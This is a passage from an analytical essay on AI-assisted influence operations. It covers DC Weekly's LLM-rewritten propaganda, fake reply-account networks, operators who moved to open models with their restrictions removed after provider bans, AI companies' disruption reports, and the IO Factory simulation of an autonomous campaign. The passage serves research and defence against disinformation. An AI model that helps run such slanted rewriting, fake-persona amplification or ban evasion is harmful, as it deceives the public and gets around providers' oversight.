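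It is less clear what people should learn. PGI wanted them to be able to detect AI use, and Boucher hoped that familiarity with the output would help them spot it. Participants in the experiments by Williams and colleagues were looking for machine-written text, yet they still judged most models' text to be human-written more than half the time. Spotting AI prose would therefore be difficult to teach effectively, and the lessons would need revising with every new model. Checking whether a newspaper has a real address, or whether its journalists have worked elsewhere, does not depend on how well the articles are written.

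## September 2023 to 2026: similar methods in real operations and research

On 20 September 2023, less than three weeks after Business Insider's article on CounterCloud, a Russian-linked news site called DC Weekly started using a language model to rewrite its articles. There is no evidence that its operators copied CounterCloud. They had been republishing other outlets' stories since 2021, apparently with simple software, so a language model was an obvious upgrade. Unlike Nea Paw, they published the results online, so researchers could study how automated writing affected a working propaganda outlet.

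### DC Weekly

DC Weekly presented itself as a Washington newspaper more than 20 years old. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, found no record of such a paper. They traced the site to a server it had shared with the websites of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016, and thought the site probably had links to the Russian government. Recorded Future (2024), a security firm that tracks a later group of similar sites, reports that Dougan has denied they belonged to a Russian influence operation.

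Until September 2023, DCWeekly copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the original outlet's name with its own. As a result, some articles referred to "Jim Hoft, the founder of DCWeekly", although Hoft founded The Gateway Pundit.

Under the new method, the site took many of its articles from Fox News. A language model reworded each one in about 200 words, and the site kept the original pictures. Linvill and Warren estimate that fewer than 1% of these stories were published with part of the model's instructions in the text. One of these passages named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the model. The site published more than a hundred stories a day, so such errors could have appeared nearly every day, which suggests that nobody was reading the articles before publication.

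The slips show that DC Weekly used a language model to help choose its articles, as CounterCloud did. Three stories ended with a "score explanation" that rated the source article 75 for importance, in one case because the article concerned alleged abuses by the US tax authority. CounterCloud's gatekeeper compared articles with a list of narratives, while DC Weekly's scores seem to have measured general news value as well as political usefulness. These explanations appeared only on published articles, so the cut-off score is unknown, and a person may have made the final choice.

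Linvill and Warren suggest that the operators added scoring after an embarrassing first day. The model had applied the same cynical tone to everything it received. It turned a weather report on Hurricane Lee into an attack on Fox for "Profiting off Fear and Misery" and gave an article on a 9/11 ceremony a headline about "Hollow Words". Nea Paw had built CounterCloud's gatekeeper to prevent this kind of mistake.

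CounterCloud argued against the articles it chose, whereas DC Weekly kept most of an article's facts and changed the slant. DC Weekly instructed the model to favour Republicans and be cynical about Democrats, NATO and American support for Ukraine. It also listed large corporations and drug companies as targets, so dozens of stories about the war between Israel and Hamas contained irrelevant remarks about "pharma". Unlike a rebuttal, a slanted rewrite doesn't have to repeat an opponent's claim, and it is less conspicuous when the model gets the tone right.

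DC Weekly credited its stories to 17 invented journalists with impressive biographies. Most of their photos came from stock libraries or belonged to unrelated people. The photo for a crime reporter called Tina Morris was of a male German IT worker, and two other journalists shared one photo. CounterCloud's method was more flexible because it created journalists automatically to suit each article. In either case, a reader who looked for the journalists' earlier work would have found nothing.

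The largest difference was that DC Weekly belonged to a campaign with ways of reaching people. In a video that appeared in late September 2023, a woman claimed she had worked at Cartier in New York and served Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, who supposedly spent $1.1 million there. Several African news sites reported the claim, one of them alongside its sponsored content. Russian media then cited the African reports, and a fake account on X (formerly Twitter) promoted the story to right-wing influencers. Users shared it in English more than 20,000 times on X alone. DC Weekly's version gave the story an apparently American source. The Italian news site Open identified the woman as a student and salon manager living in St Petersburg.

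At least eleven other false stories followed much the same route. The stories that spread therefore started with a person performing for a camera. The model's articles mainly helped DC Weekly look like a real newspaper when it published one.

### The effect of the switch

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues used the sudden change at DC Weekly as a natural experiment. They downloaded a nearly complete record of the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier, busier period. The researchers chose that period because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase.

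The slump is still a problem because it could mean that the operators were preparing a relaunch, perhaps with more money or staff. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other internal changes either. Faster writing is an unlikely explanation, since the old software could copy an article almost instantly. A better one may be that the operators had more material. Previously they needed sources that already had the slant they wanted, but a language model could add that slant to a mainstream article or translate an article from Russian state media.

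To test whether the site's coverage had widened, the researchers used a statistical model that described each article as a mixture of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of each mixture,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. This is an imperfect measure of a newspaper's breadth, because a paper that covered a different single topic in every article would score zero. The change in sources is more direct evidence that the site had a wider range of stories to draw on.

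In a separate test, average scores for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and those for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have wanted this change, or it may have been an unintended effect of the new method.

Wack and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants read an article, rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 5, and rated the credibility of the website. Both sets increased agreement. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the credibility ratings were almost identical.

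The survey is much stronger evidence than Nea Paw's "90% convincing", because independent readers judged articles from a real campaign. Experienced partisan writers wrote most of the older articles, so matching them was a reasonable test. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two sets were equally persuasive, and 20 articles about one war can't represent the whole site. The survey also can't show how many people would have found DC Weekly on their own, or whether any change in their opinions would have lasted.

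### Automated replies and likes

CounterCloud also wrote tweets, but never sent them. A very similar operation did post on X during the 2024 US election. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) found at least 686 accounts that had together made more than 130,000 posts by September 2024. The accounts posed as conservative Americans, and every post was a reply to a real user. Most of the political posts supported Donald Trump or Republican candidates for Congress. Many other posts were about sport, probably to make the accounts look ordinary.

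The average account had about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, but replying still got a typical post several dozen views. At 36 views each, 130,000 replies would get about 4.7 million views in total. The posts drew only 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts, or one reaction for every 23 posts. When real people answered, the accounts never continued the conversation. Linvill and Warren compare the network to yard signs, which are meant to show passers-by that a candidate has support, not to win an argument.

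CounterCloud could also mark friendly tweets for a like or a retweet. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that went further. The service's operator used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. For each post by another user, Claude decided whether an account should comment on, like, share or ignore it, based on that account's invented political views.

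The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though not all of those people necessarily responded. Nothing the service posted went viral, and Anthropic thought the operator preferred long-term contact to sudden popularity. Anthropic banned the accounts that were using Claude.

### Open models and the limits of bans

A ban ends access to only one company's models. The 686-account network started with an OpenAI model, then switched to an open model with fewer restrictions in June 2024. Its output rose markedly that month, although the presidential campaign was also becoming busier. Nea Paw had expected the gap between ChatGPT and open models to stop mattering at about that time.

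CopyCop, the network of fake news sites that Recorded Future attributes to Dougan, is a longer test of that prediction. The company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites that year. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers that ran the network's altered versions of Llama 3. In January 2025 Dougan complained publicly that no existing models were very good for promoting Russian news, because they had a Western bias.

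Nea Paw was right that an open model would be good enough for this kind of work, though it was still unreliable. In February 2025 one CopyCop site published the model's reply that it could not visit external websites. Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's restrictions made it worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but DC Weekly published similar mistakes when it used OpenAI's model, so the mistakes alone don't show how much less reliable the open model was. The operators evidently didn't consider them serious enough to stop.

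No provider could monitor CopyCop's models, so Recorded Future connected the network's sites through their domain registrations and shared servers. This method would have worked regardless of who or what wrote the articles. Providers of hosted models can ban accounts, but a ban may only interrupt an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce fake news.

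AI providers can catch a campaign before it finds an audience. Anthropic found a French advertising agency using Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Like DC Weekly, the agency rewrote real stories and signed them with the names of invented journalists. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement before Anthropic banned the account. Anthropic can't directly see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, so it had to rely on public sources and other firms to find out.

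### How far the material travelled

Operators can build an elaborate front and still reach few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a list of famous experts and its own index of national sovereignty, which favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including a paper on migration that the site attributed to a professor of food science. The operators in Russia mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site.

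Typical posts received few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads. Category One covers material confined to one community on one platform, and higher categories require wider exposure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works poorly for campaigns that don't need wide exposure, such as the service Anthropic reported in 2025. A low rating therefore doesn't rule out an effect on a small, carefully chosen audience.

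A more successful Russian operation came to light in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operators appear to have controlled through an invented person. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

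An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles in other publications under false names, which gave it access to their existing readers. CounterCloud's invented journalists wrote for an invented newspaper that would have had to find its own readers.

The same contrast appears within a single network, CopyCop. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that its new AI-generated articles had received little or no attention on social media. Its targeted stories, which include forged documents and faked video interviews, often get attention after pro-Russian influencers share them. AI helps make some of those videos too, so AI use alone doesn't explain the difference. People with existing followings promoted the stories that spread, but not most of the automated articles.

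### IO Factory

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Olejnik's simulated campaign. It contains an artificial social network, simulated users called civilians, and AI operators with accounts on the network. An AI manager sends the operators guidance but can't post. The campaign has ten phases, including studying the population, inventing narratives, publishing, amplifying and adapting. After measuring the campaign's progress, the manager can revise the guidance and send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

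A post has no effect until a civilian encounters it. A language model then judges whether the post is relevant to the attitude that the campaign wants to change, which direction it favours and how persuasive it is. The software changes the civilian's attitude, on a scale from 0 to 10, by

Δ = *p τ u r λ d γ*.

Here *p* is the judged persuasiveness, *τ* is the civilian's trust in the source and *u* is a weight for that civilian. The factor *r* reduces the effect of repeated exposure, *λ* sets how quickly this attitude changes, *d* gives the direction and *γ* is the judge's confidence. If a civilian doesn't trust a source at all, its posts have no effect on them, however persuasive they are.

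The main experiments had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a baseline run without operators. Compared with the baselines, one campaign raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three differences were statistically significant. A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested whether the software could work at that size.

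The results don't estimate real persuasion, as Olejnik and colleagues state. The formula is built on an assumption about how much a message moves its reader, which is what a study of persuasion would need to measure. Statistical significance shows only that the simulated effect appeared consistently under those assumptions. One in eleven accounts on the network was an operator, and about half the civilians had some recorded interaction with them, a level of access few real campaigns could expect.

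Olejnik's claim to have run the first fully autonomous information operation covers more of a campaign than Nea Paw's claim did. In its unattended tests, which lasted three days and two days, CounterCloud only chose articles and tweets and wrote responses, and Nea Paw supplied the narratives. In IO Factory, the researchers set the goal, the direction of change and the operating limits, and the AI agents developed the narratives and chose their own actions.

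IO Factory's agents worked in an easier environment, however. CounterCloud had to work with whatever real news outlets published that day. IO Factory's manager received direct measurements of how civilians' attitudes were changing, while a real propagandist has to guess at attitudes from likes and views. Olejnik and colleagues also left tests of platform moderation for future work, so the agents didn't face a determined attempt to remove them.

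The Bangladesh operation published to real platforms. Its software generated fabricated stories in batches, other tools turned them into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube months ahead. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous, with little human oversight after setup. It was similar to CounterCloud with publishing enabled, but Anthropic describes no mechanism for changing the stories in response to viewers, and scheduling videos that early would leave little room for one.
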